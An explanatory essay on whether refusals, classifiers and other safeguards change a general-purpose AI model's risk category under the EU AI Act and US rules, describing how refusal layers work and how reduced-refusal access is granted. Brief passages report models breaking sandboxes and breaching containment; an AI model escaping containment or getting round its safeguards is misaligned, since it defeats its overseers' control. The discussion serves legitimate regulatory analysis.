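# Do Refusals Lower a General-Purpose AI Model's Regulatory Risk Category?

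## What are refusals and risk categories?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks, including writing software, explaining chemistry and translating contracts. Some of what they can do is dangerous, so the companies that train them make them refuse certain requests. In a refusal, the model declines to answer or a filter blocks the exchange. Lawmakers have started to sort AI into risk categories, with heavier duties or a ban for the higher ones. The European Union did this in its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Rules differ on whether refusals should lower a model's category.

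Should the law treat a model the same way in every setting where it is used? One model might run a public chatbot that refuses questions about building weapons. A phone company might use the same model for help on its website, with an instruction to discuss only billing. A security firm that the model's maker has vetted might use a version with fewer safeguards, because its staff write attack code to test their clients' defences. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. The trained parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned, are the same in all three settings.

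The chatbot gives a member of the public far less help with dangerous tasks than the security firm gets from its version, and that difference could reasonably matter under a law about harm. But the chatbot still has all the dangerous abilities. The company can remove the safeguards by changing a setting, and a user may find a jailbreak, a way of getting help that the safeguards should have blocked.

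The first and third settings are real products. In June 2026, the US company Anthropic announced two versions of the same underlying model in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. One is public, and the other has the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic again offers one model under two names, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one.

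### Where a refusal can sit

Here, "developer" can mean a model developer, which trains the model, or an application developer, which builds a product on someone else's model, as the phone company did. Both can set refusals, but in different places.

Training is the deepest of these places, and the model developer controls it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither application developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule covers requests for help with making a bomb, while tone and format are defaults.

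These are aims, and the trained model only approximates them. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not yet fully match its *Model Spec* (2025): training can lag behind a new version of the rules, no training covers every situation that arises in real use, and a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The *Model Spec* also acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. A trained refusal is therefore a strong tendency that can still fail. Removing it permanently requires retraining the model, which only the developer can do for most commercial models. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, anyone with the skill and hardware can do it too.

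The phone company's billing rule is in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The application developer writes this rule and can delete it in a minute. The developer cannot use the system prompt to cancel OpenAI's hard rules, because those rank above the developer's instructions.

Model developers also write system prompts for their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its test report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, improved the results. An application developer that builds on the same model writes its own prompt, so it doesn't get this benefit unless it adds similar instructions.

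A safety classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. Fable 5.1 has one for cyberattacks, which Anthropic says works in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines that traffic, and its output and the probe's result together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, the user then gets an answer from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of only a refusal.

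Safeguards can make two products with identical parameters perform very differently. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the model produced a complete working exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic does not report cyber scores for Fable 5.1, the public product. Its classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests, so the product performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and nobody had disguised the test questions to get past the classifiers.

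Only the company that runs the classifier can switch it off or move its threshold. It can do so for everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, while maintaining that the safeguards are as robust as before. The company can also make the change only for chosen customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes offering vetted defenders fewer classifier refusals than other users of the same model get.

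The help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, shows how fine this control can get. After OpenAI approves a customer, an administrator there must still enable reduced refusals for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn on a toggle, which is off by default. A user can therefore be refused, turn on the toggle, and get an answer to the same question from the same model.

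Removing a classifier leaves the model's refusal training in place. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious requests to its coding and computer-use agents at about the same rate as other recent Claude models. To see what a model does with no safeguards, the company uses a "helpful-only" version from the training process.

Terms of use prohibit certain uses but don't block them, so a user can ignore the terms without having to remove them. The model developer writes them, and an application developer may add its own. They cover what the software cannot detect. For example, Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to their own customers. A model cannot check who owns a server because, as OpenAI points out, it has only the current conversation to go on. The company enforces the terms by monitoring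 use and withdrawing access.

Of these four, only training is part of the model. The other three belong to the service around it, so a customer who downloaded only the parameters would not get them. EU law makes nearly the same distinction.

### Models, systems, and who answers for them

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions now in force. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that "displays significant generality" and can do many different kinds of task competently, however its provider brings it to market. Under that definition, selling the same parameters under two names, one with a classifier and one without, should not affect whether they count as a GPAI model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as GPAI if its training took more than 10²³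 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model above that figure that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather does not count, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

An AI system takes an input and returns a prediction, a text or a decision. In practice, it consists of a model, its interface, its system prompt and any filters around it. The Act calls it a general-purpose AI system if it runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The public chatbot plainly is one. The billing assistant is harder to classify because its owner wants it for a single purpose, but the model behind it can still write a poem or debug a program, and one sentence in a system prompt probably does not remove that ability.

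The Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. In the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that puts a system into service under its own name for its own use is also a provider. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

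In the first setting, the company that trained the model is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. Anthropic states that for its models, the provider in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) is a subsidiary called Anthropic Ireland. Someone at home asking the chatbot for a recipe is neither a provider nor a deployer. If the phone company built the billing assistant and runs it under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer of that system. If it instead bought a finished assistant that a software firm sells under the firm's own brand, the software firm is the provider and the phone company is only the deployer. The vetted security firm is a deployer as long as it just uses what it was given. The provider of the model is the same in all these cases.

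That changes only when someone substantially alters the model itself. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's test, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The phone company did no training when it wrote its system prompt, so it is far below that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

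### What a category rests on

Rules assign categories based on what a model can do, what a system is for, or what a system produces, and the AI Act uses all three. It places a general-purpose model in a stricter class, "systemic risk", if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classifies software as a high-risk system if the provider intends it for selecting job applicants. The amendments of July 2026 added a ban on systems that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

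The effect of a refusal on a model's risk category depends on whether the category is based on capability, intended purpose or output. Capability here means what a model can do when its safeguards do not stop it, so adding a classifier in front of the model does not change its capability. Intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so a written exclusion that blocks nothing could in principle matter more than a filter that stops thousands of requests a day. Whether the refusal works matters directly only when the category is based on output.

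The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A refusal that works makes harm less probable, so it lowers the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. But lawmakers did not have to sort models by residual risk, and they chose capabilities as the criterion for the systemic-risk class.

People often confuse three questions: which category applies to a model, which duties follow from that category, and whether the model's safeguards satisfy those duties. Suppose a company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act then presumes that the model has the capabilities that define the systemic-risk class, which settles the category unless the company can rebut the presumption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company must then assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, including through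 evaluations, as well as maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Refusals are part of how the company meets the duty to mitigate. If they hold up well, the company is closer to complying, but the model remains in the systemic-risk class and the duties still apply.

The questions should be kept apart because if refusals could take a model out of the stricter class, they would also remove the duties to evaluate the model and keep mitigating its risks, and nobody would be bound by those duties to check that the refusals work. The counterargument is that a company that has spent heavily on safeguards gets the same label as one that has spent nothing, which may weaken the incentive to invest in them. The spending still buys compliance, but compliance has value only if a regulator checks for it.

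Under the ban on sexual deepfake systems, however, the quality of a system's refusals helps determine its risk category. If a system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, though not its intended purpose, the provider breaks the ban only if the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them.

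## Do refusals count when a model is classified by its capabilities?

The ban on sexual deepfake systems is unusual in the AI Act. The European Commission holds that refusals, however well they work, do not change whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. It bases this on its reading of Articles 51 and 52, which is probably correct, although a provider could dispute it. The provider in these articles is usually the model developer. An application developer that only writes a system prompt for someone else's model has no part in the procedure.

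### How a model enters the class

Under the Act, "high-impact capabilities" are those that reach the level of the most advanced models. Article 51 calls for technical tools such as benchmarks to judge whether a model has them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes from that month's amendments.

Article 51 doesn't name any benchmarks or passing scores. The Commission can add them later, but the test that providers can apply today is the presumption for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before there is a model to test. Refusals don't affect whether a model has passed the threshold, because they don't change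 the number of operations used to train it.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It must estimate that figure before it starts the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. Because the estimate is over the threshold, the company must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. It reports the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number. At this point the company may have only a budget and a dataset. Refusal training normally comes after pre-training, so the model does not refuse anything yet, and any argument about its refusals would have to rely on the company's plans.

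If a provider does not notify the Commission that its model belongs in the class, the Commission may designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the provider.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users, but none concerns safeguards. The Commission adds in an online FAQ that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

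Starting six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". A provider might cite much better refusals as its new reason. The guidelines do not expressly rule this out for designated models, but the request would probably fail because the Commission would judge it by the same Annex XIII criteria.

### Arguing a model out of the class

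Under Article 52(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider of a model above the threshold may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The provider submits these arguments with its notification, although the Commission may take later information into account. Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the guidelines explain how the Commission will handle the arguments.

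The simplest argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, for example because the training run went badly. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present such risks. The European Commission expects the provider to submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, data curation, training techniques and expected tool use.

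The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one that used fifty times as many.

The Commission decides whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with the leading models at the time of notification, and it expects the bar to rise as capabilities do. A company could therefore train a model in 2027 that only equals one from the 2025 frontier and argue that it no longer belongs in the class, even though it could give an attacker as much help as the 2025 model could. Membership in the class depends on how a model compares with its competitors and only roughly reflects how dangerous it is. A provider could fairly complain that its model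 can leave the class because other companies have overtaken it, but not because it has become safer to use.

A provider can also concede that its model is among the most capable and argue that it presents no systemic risk anyway. The European Commission accepts in paragraph 33 that there may be such cases, and its *General FAQ* on the guidelines similarly allows for models that pose no systemic risk "for other reasons". Neither passage gives an example.

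In paragraph 40, the Commission rules out refusals as a reason to keep a model out of the class, because mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are "not suitable grounds" for doing so. The exclusion covers planned mitigations, which matters because many providers will notify the Commission before they have built their safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count its refusals towards that work, which Article 55 requires of every provider in the class.

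These duties continue while a provider contests its classification. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If the facts behind the decision change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

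### Are refusals a "specific characteristic" of a model?

The European Commission (2025) says in its online FAQ that built-in safety measures, "such as output filters", generally don't affect whether a model is classified as a systemic-risk model. Its reason is that mitigations don't change the fact that the model presents "(acceptable) systemic risk".

By adding "acceptable" in brackets, the Commission concedes that safeguards can reduce a risk to a tolerable level. But it still classifies the model by its risk before safeguards, whereas a company that points to its refusals is describing residual risk. According to the FAQ, a provider may contest the classification if its model would present no systemic risks even without its safety and security measures.

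Article 52(2) contains neither that test nor the word "mitigation". A provider could reasonably argue that trained refusals are a characteristic of its model, because they are in the parameters, along with its knowledge of chemistry, and come with the model when someone downloads it. That argument is harder to make for a safety classifier, which the company can disconnect. The literal wording therefore favours trained refusals over classifiers, but paragraph 40 does not distinguish between them.

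The provider could also argue from the definition of systemic risk, which requires more than high-impact capabilities. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. If a model's refusals were so dependable that nobody could reasonably foresee serious harm, the provider could say that the model did not meet this part of the definition. It could add that the exceptional cases in paragraph 33 could not exist if capability alone decided the classification.

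I expect these arguments to fail, mainly because of Article 55. If refusals took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have that article's duty to mitigate, and could then weaken those same refusals.

The word "exceptionally" also weakens the provider's case. The leading companies all train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so an exception for refusals would exempt most of the models the class is meant to cover. Providers also cannot easily call harm unforeseeable when people are known to look for jailbreaks.

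The argument from Article 55 has a weakness, though. The guidelines already allow exclusions based on facts that might change, and the provider must notify again if those facts do change. The Commission could have accepted very strong safeguards on the same terms, requiring a new notification from any company that loosened them.

This doesn't work because safeguards can fail even when the provider hasn't changed them. A user can find a new jailbreak, and a provider outside the class has no duty under Article 55 to look for one. A real lack of ability is usually more stable, because rephrasing a question is unlikely to help if the model never learned how to do the task.

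The Commission's position is therefore strongest for safety classifiers and somewhat weaker for refusals that are part of the model. The hardest case would be a model whose trained refusals had survived years of serious attempts to break them. The provider of such a model might point out that the Commission's answer was "generally", which allows for exceptions.

### Knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it withholds

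One company might train a model without any papers on making viruses more transmissible, so the model cannot explain how to do it. A competitor might train on all those papers and teach its model to refuse questions about them. As long as the competitor's model keeps refusing, a member of the public gets no help from either model.

The European Commission might still treat the two differently. In paragraph 35 it lists "data curation and processing techniques" and training techniques among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities, so the company that filtered its data could submit the filtering as evidence that its model lacks an ability. Its competitor's model has the ability but refuses to use it, so paragraph 40 applies and the refusals don't count.

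This is an inference from the two paragraphs. The Commission has not written that removing dangerous knowledge can take a model out of the class, and there are good reasons to doubt that it often would.

Classification depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models in general. A model that knows nothing about viruses could still be the best in the world at programming. Its provider could hardly deny that it has high-impact capabilities and would have to argue that it still presents no systemic risk, but the gap in biology would not reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

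Filtering might also count as a mitigation. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives both training models to refuse and filtering their training data as examples of safety mitigations. If the Commission uses "mitigation" in the same sense in paragraph 40, it would disregard both.

The test in the FAQ, however, requires the Commission to imagine the model without its safety measures. The company can easily switch off a classifier, and it can test a "helpful-only" version of the model without trained refusals. But to find out what the model would be like without data filtering, the company would have to train another model on the full data, and the results would apply to that other model. I think this is the best reason to treat missing knowledge as a fact about capability, whatever the company's motive for leaving it out.

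If the Commission accepted this, companies would have a reason to remove dangerous knowledge instead of only restricting access to it. Removing it could hinder legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need some of the same papers. The benefit would depend on whether other people could restore the knowledge by retraining the model.

Paragraph 35 also lists expected tool use, which depends partly on the service, since a company can decide after training whether to connect its model to a web browser or let it run code. A provider might therefore be able to rely on limits to the tools its model can use, even though it cannot rely on limits to what the model will answer. The guidelines don't explain how firm such a limit would have to be. A company could presumably remove it as quickly as it could switch off a classifier.

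### One model under several names

Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a company cannot avoid the problem by treating its most heavily guarded version as a separate model. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the same provider develops from that run, before or after release, is the same model. This includes work that someone else does on the provider's behalf.

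For example, Anthropic presents Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one model with different safeguards, so a single classification should cover both. Anthropic could not take Fable 5.2 out of the class by pointing to its classifiers while Mythos 5.2 stayed in.

The same should be true of versions that never leave the company. The Commission treats different stages of development as one model, so a helpful-only version counts as an earlier or parallel stage of the public model. This implies, though the Commission doesn't say so explicitly, that test results from the helpful-only version are evidence about the public model. A provider could not rebut those results by submitting a second set with refusals switched on.

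Paragraph 23 also affects the argument about missing knowledge. If a company filters its data before pre-training, every version of the model lacks the filtered material. If it tries to erase the knowledge afterwards, the earlier version still has it, and the Commission treats both versions as one model. Early filtering would therefore be much better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than later erasure. A different rule applies when another company modifies the model.

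Treating later versions as the same model can also delay compliance. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the European Commission acknowledges that this transition period may cover a version released now. A company could therefore take a model from an old pre-training run, release a version with weaker refusals under a new name, and possibly have no obligations under these rules until August 2027.

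The Commission describes the approach as its position "for now". It chose the pre-training run as the boundary because companies constantly make small changes to their models, and nobody has yet found a good way to decide which changes matter. However, outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a new product is a new model.

### How US definitions treat safeguards

The clearest statement that safeguards do not affect a model's category is in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model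 met the definition "even if" its developer gave it to users with technical safeguards against misuse of those abilities.

A provider reading Article 52(2) has to turn to the Commission's non-binding guidelines to learn that safeguards don't count, whereas the American order settled this in the definition itself. The definition also covered models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks well, so a model trained on filtered data might still have been covered if a little extra training could restore the missing knowledge. The order would therefore have distinguished less sharply than the EU guidelines do between models that lack knowledge and models that refuse to provide it.

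State laws use a simpler test. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training a model to refuse slightly increases it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

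California reserves its heavier duties for model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Refusals don't change a model's training compute or its developer's revenue. As in the EU, refusals matter after classification, because these developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

A pure compute threshold is easy to apply and leaves no room for dispute once the compute is calculated. But it misses any dangerous model trained with less compute, whether or not the model refuses requests. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, while SB 53 contains no comparable power.

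### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, so it could reject the reading in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A provider that ignored paragraph 40 would still be taking a risk, because the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

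The Commission began with requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission is therefore already examining how these providers manage their risks.

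The European Commission appears to have moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Alerts from the scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, can lead to a designation. The panel has since contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, covers those requests and the panel's plans for work on evaluations and cyber risk, but mentions no designation.

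Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No list appears to be public yet, and no provider is publicly known to have contested a classification. The companies with the strongest safeguards may see little point in contesting one, since their models are plainly among the most advanced and they would have to meet the duties while the Commission considered their arguments. A company just over the compute threshold is more likely to mount a serious challenge to paragraph 40, because leaving the class would save it a larger share of its costs.

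## Does excluding high-risk uses keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category?

Excluding high-risk uses can keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider states the exclusion consistently in everything it publishes about the product. The category depends on a system's intended purpose, so a provider has more control over it than over the systemic-risk class, which depends on capability. Refusals have no formal role in this test, although they may help a provider show that the exclusion is sincere. The provider is the model developer in the case of ChatGPT, and the application developer in the case of an assistant that runs on someone else's model.

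### How the category works

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 6(2), which matters more for a general assistant, covers the uses that Annex III lists in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. A system's purpose must include one of the listed uses; working in one of these areas isn't enough. For example, in employment, point 4(a) covers recruiting and selecting people, which includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

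In paragraph 70 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" under Article 6(2). A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person review every decision, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission describes as "by definition, a use outside the intended purpose". Suppose a company sells a tool for summarising contracts, and a manager pastes in ten CVs and asks which applicant is best. The company could have foreseen this, but it is misuse, so the tool stays out of the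 high-risk category. The provider has to assess whether the product is high-risk before putting it on the market, regardless of whether anyone later uses it for hiring.

A system with a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. The European Commission treats the article's four conditions as exhaustive and doesn't allow a separate assessment of the system's risk. A provider therefore can't qualify for the exemption by showing that refusals have reduced the residual risk. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people, which include an assistant that ranks applicants by their skills and likely performance.

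### What paragraph 12 adds

The contract tool has one obvious purpose, but providers often sell general assistants as useful for almost anything. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functions and capabilities. Hiring is plainly a feasible and reasonably foreseeable use of a current assistant.

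A provider that advertises an assistant for every business task and never mentions hiring has therefore probably included hiring among its intended uses. The Commission considers a ban in the terms of service insufficient if the product's examples or overall presentation promote the banned use, and it wants limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". It also looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not name.

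The draft treats foreseeability in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 10, foreseeable misuse is outside the intended purpose, while in paragraph 12 foreseeability helps to bring a use inside it. The most likely explanation is that a foreseeable use counts as misuse if the provider has clearly ruled it out, but as part of the intended purpose if the provider has promised general usefulness without limits.

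A provider could object that Article 3(12) refers to uses the provider has "specified", and that leaving a use unmentioned doesn't specify it. This objection is weak if the provider promises help with any business task, which includes hiring, but stronger if it lists twelve tasks and leaves hiring out. These guidelines also won't be binding, so a provider could argue the point in court.

Paragraphs 10 to 14 concern what the provider tells its customers. They don't mention refusals, system prompts or filters, and the closest they come to discussing the software's behaviour is the reference to feasible uses.

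### One assistant in six versions

Suppose a software firm builds a general assistant on another company's model and sells it to businesses. In the system prompt, the firm instructs the model to refuse to rank job applicants. The firm is both the application developer and the provider of the assistant. The cases in the table differ in the firm's marketing, its documents and how the assistant behaves. The categories are inferences from the draft and assume that the firm has properly excluded every other use in Annex III.

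| Version | Marketing | Terms and documentation | Behaviour | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "For any task in your business" | Do not mention hiring | Refuses reliably | High-risk |
| 2 | "For any task in your business" | Only the terms of service exclude hiring | Refuses reliably | Probably high-risk |
| 3 | Shows a recruiter picking the best of 50 CVs | Only the terms of service exclude hiring | Refuses reliably | High-risk |
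| 4 | Shows email and research, and rules out hiring | All exclude hiring | Refuses reliably | Not high-risk |
| 5 | Same as version 4 | All exclude hiring | Refuses some requests and answers others | Not high-risk, with a weaker case |
| 6 | Same as version 4 | All exclude hiring | Ranks applicants whenever asked | Probably not high-risk, but open to challenge |

In version 1, the firm limits the product through a system prompt that customers can't see, and nothing in the firm's materials rules out using the product for hiring. The firm could fix this by stating the limit in its advertising, instructions, terms and technical documentation, which would turn version 1 into version 4 without changing the software.

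Version 3 is a strange product because it is advertised for hiring but refuses to do it. It is still high-risk under the draft because its presentation promotes that use. The firm could also delete the refusal at any time after the advertisement had attracted recruiters.

Versions 1 and 6 are the hardest pair to justify, because the assistant that never ranks anyone is high-risk while the one that ranks people on request probably isn't. A critic could fairly object that this rewards written exclusions more than actual safeguards. The best defence is that customers can learn from a clear exclusion which uses the firm has prepared the product for, and those who ignore it may have to take on the provider's duties. This works only if customers read the exclusion and somebody enforces those duties.

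The exclusion can also cost the firm a lot of business. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that many general-purpose AI providers explicitly market their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on Annex III. To stay out of the category, such a provider would have to stop promoting the listed uses in each area. The assumption behind the table is therefore hard to meet, because an assistant is still high-risk if its provider excludes hiring but advertises it for grading exams or checking whether people can repay loans.

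A ban on "ranking" would also be too narrow. For the European Commission, evaluating candidates includes any assessment of their suitability, merit or potential that appreciably influences the decision, even a qualitative one. An assistant that refuses to rank ten applicants but describes how well each one fits the job is still evaluating them. A recruiter could also ask for a score for each CV and sort the scores in a spreadsheet. The exclusion and the refusal both need to cover evaluation in general.

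The firm could still allow some help with hiring under Article 6(3). In the Commission's examples, a tool can convert application files to another format or sort degrees into standard categories, as long as it doesn't judge them. It can also write a job description from tasks and qualifications that a human recruiter has already chosen. If the tool chooses the required qualifications itself, it loses the exemption, because they can affect who gets the job. To allow the first kind of job description and refuse the second, the firm has to write a fairly subtle instruction, and the model has to follow it.

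### Does a working refusal support the exclusion?

A working refusal makes a stated exclusion more credible. The Irish law firm William Fry warns in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* that contractual exclusions without "coherent operational substance" won't protect providers. This goes further than the Commission, whose wording asks only for coherent descriptions, but it is a sensible prediction of how an investigator would think. The provider of version 6 would have to explain why it did nothing to prevent a use it claims not to want, whereas the provider of version 4 could show its system prompt and test results.

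A refusal might also help under the feasibility part of paragraph 12. If the assistant reliably declines to evaluate applicants, a customer can't easily use it for hiring, so there is less reason to interpret a vague description as including hiring. This would help version 2 most. But the Commission writes that it will include high-risk uses "in particular" where they are feasible, so feasibility may not be a requirement. The Commission also refers to the system's capabilities, and the underlying model can rank applicants once the firm deletes the instruction.

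One of the European Commission's footnotes gives some support to providers that rely on how their systems behave. In it, the Commission says that software for comparing business tenders isn't high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of selecting or evaluating an offer from a self-employed person. But using the software must not result in the de facto selection or evaluation of the person instead of the proposal. A refusal that stops the software from judging the bidder would help the provider meet that condition. At least in this case, the Commission is willing to look beyond the label at what happens in use.

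A more inventive argument is that the refusal message counts as one of the provider's "statements" under Article 3(12), since it tells the user that the product is not for use in hiring. This argument would probably fail because the Commission wants the limit to appear in all the materials, and customers see the message only after they have the product and only if they ask for something it refuses.

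If a model refuses hiring tasks unreliably, that shows it can be used for hiring, but not that the provider intends this use. In version 5, every document rules out hiring, so getting the model to rank candidates anyway is foreseeable misuse. The same failures would weaken the provider's case more in version 2, where it advertises the system broadly and has little besides the refusal to show that hiring isn't an intended use.

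How the provider responds when refusals fail could also matter. Suppose the firm learns that a tenth of its customers use the assistant to rank applicants. If its sales staff then tell those customers how to word their requests, the firm is promoting that use, and an authority could treat the advice as one of the firm's statements. The case against the firm is weaker if it only fails to fix the refusal, because Article 3(12) concerns the information a provider supplies.

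EU legislators have made refusals count elsewhere in the AI Act. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that the recitals to the July 2026 amendments list refusal training among the safeguards relevant to the ban on sexual deepfake systems. The Commission describes no comparable safeguards test for the high-risk category.

### What happens when a customer uses it for hiring?

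Suppose a retailer buys version 4 and uses it to choose shop staff. It writes its own instructions for screening applicants, finds wording that gets past the refusal, and makes the assistant part of its recruitment procedure. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25(1)(c) in paragraph 14, a company can take on a provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a non-high-risk system already on the market in a way that makes the system high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

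The retailer began as a deployer and is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Once the rules apply, it will need, among other things, technical documentation and a quality management system for software it didn't build and a model it has probably never been able to inspect. The software firm remains the provider of the general assistant, which stays outside the high-risk category.

The outcome is less clear if one manager pastes in some CVs against company policy. The retailer hasn't formally adopted a new purpose, and paragraph 14 doesn't specify whether a single use is enough to modify the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should include more detail.

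Refusals may matter more here than for the original classification. If the refusal works, the retailer has to get around it deliberately and can hardly claim that it didn't know about the limit. If it fails, the manager may get a ranking with no sign that the firm excluded this use, and the retailer could take on a provider's duties without noticing. An unreliable refusal can therefore be a bigger legal problem for the retailer than for the firm.

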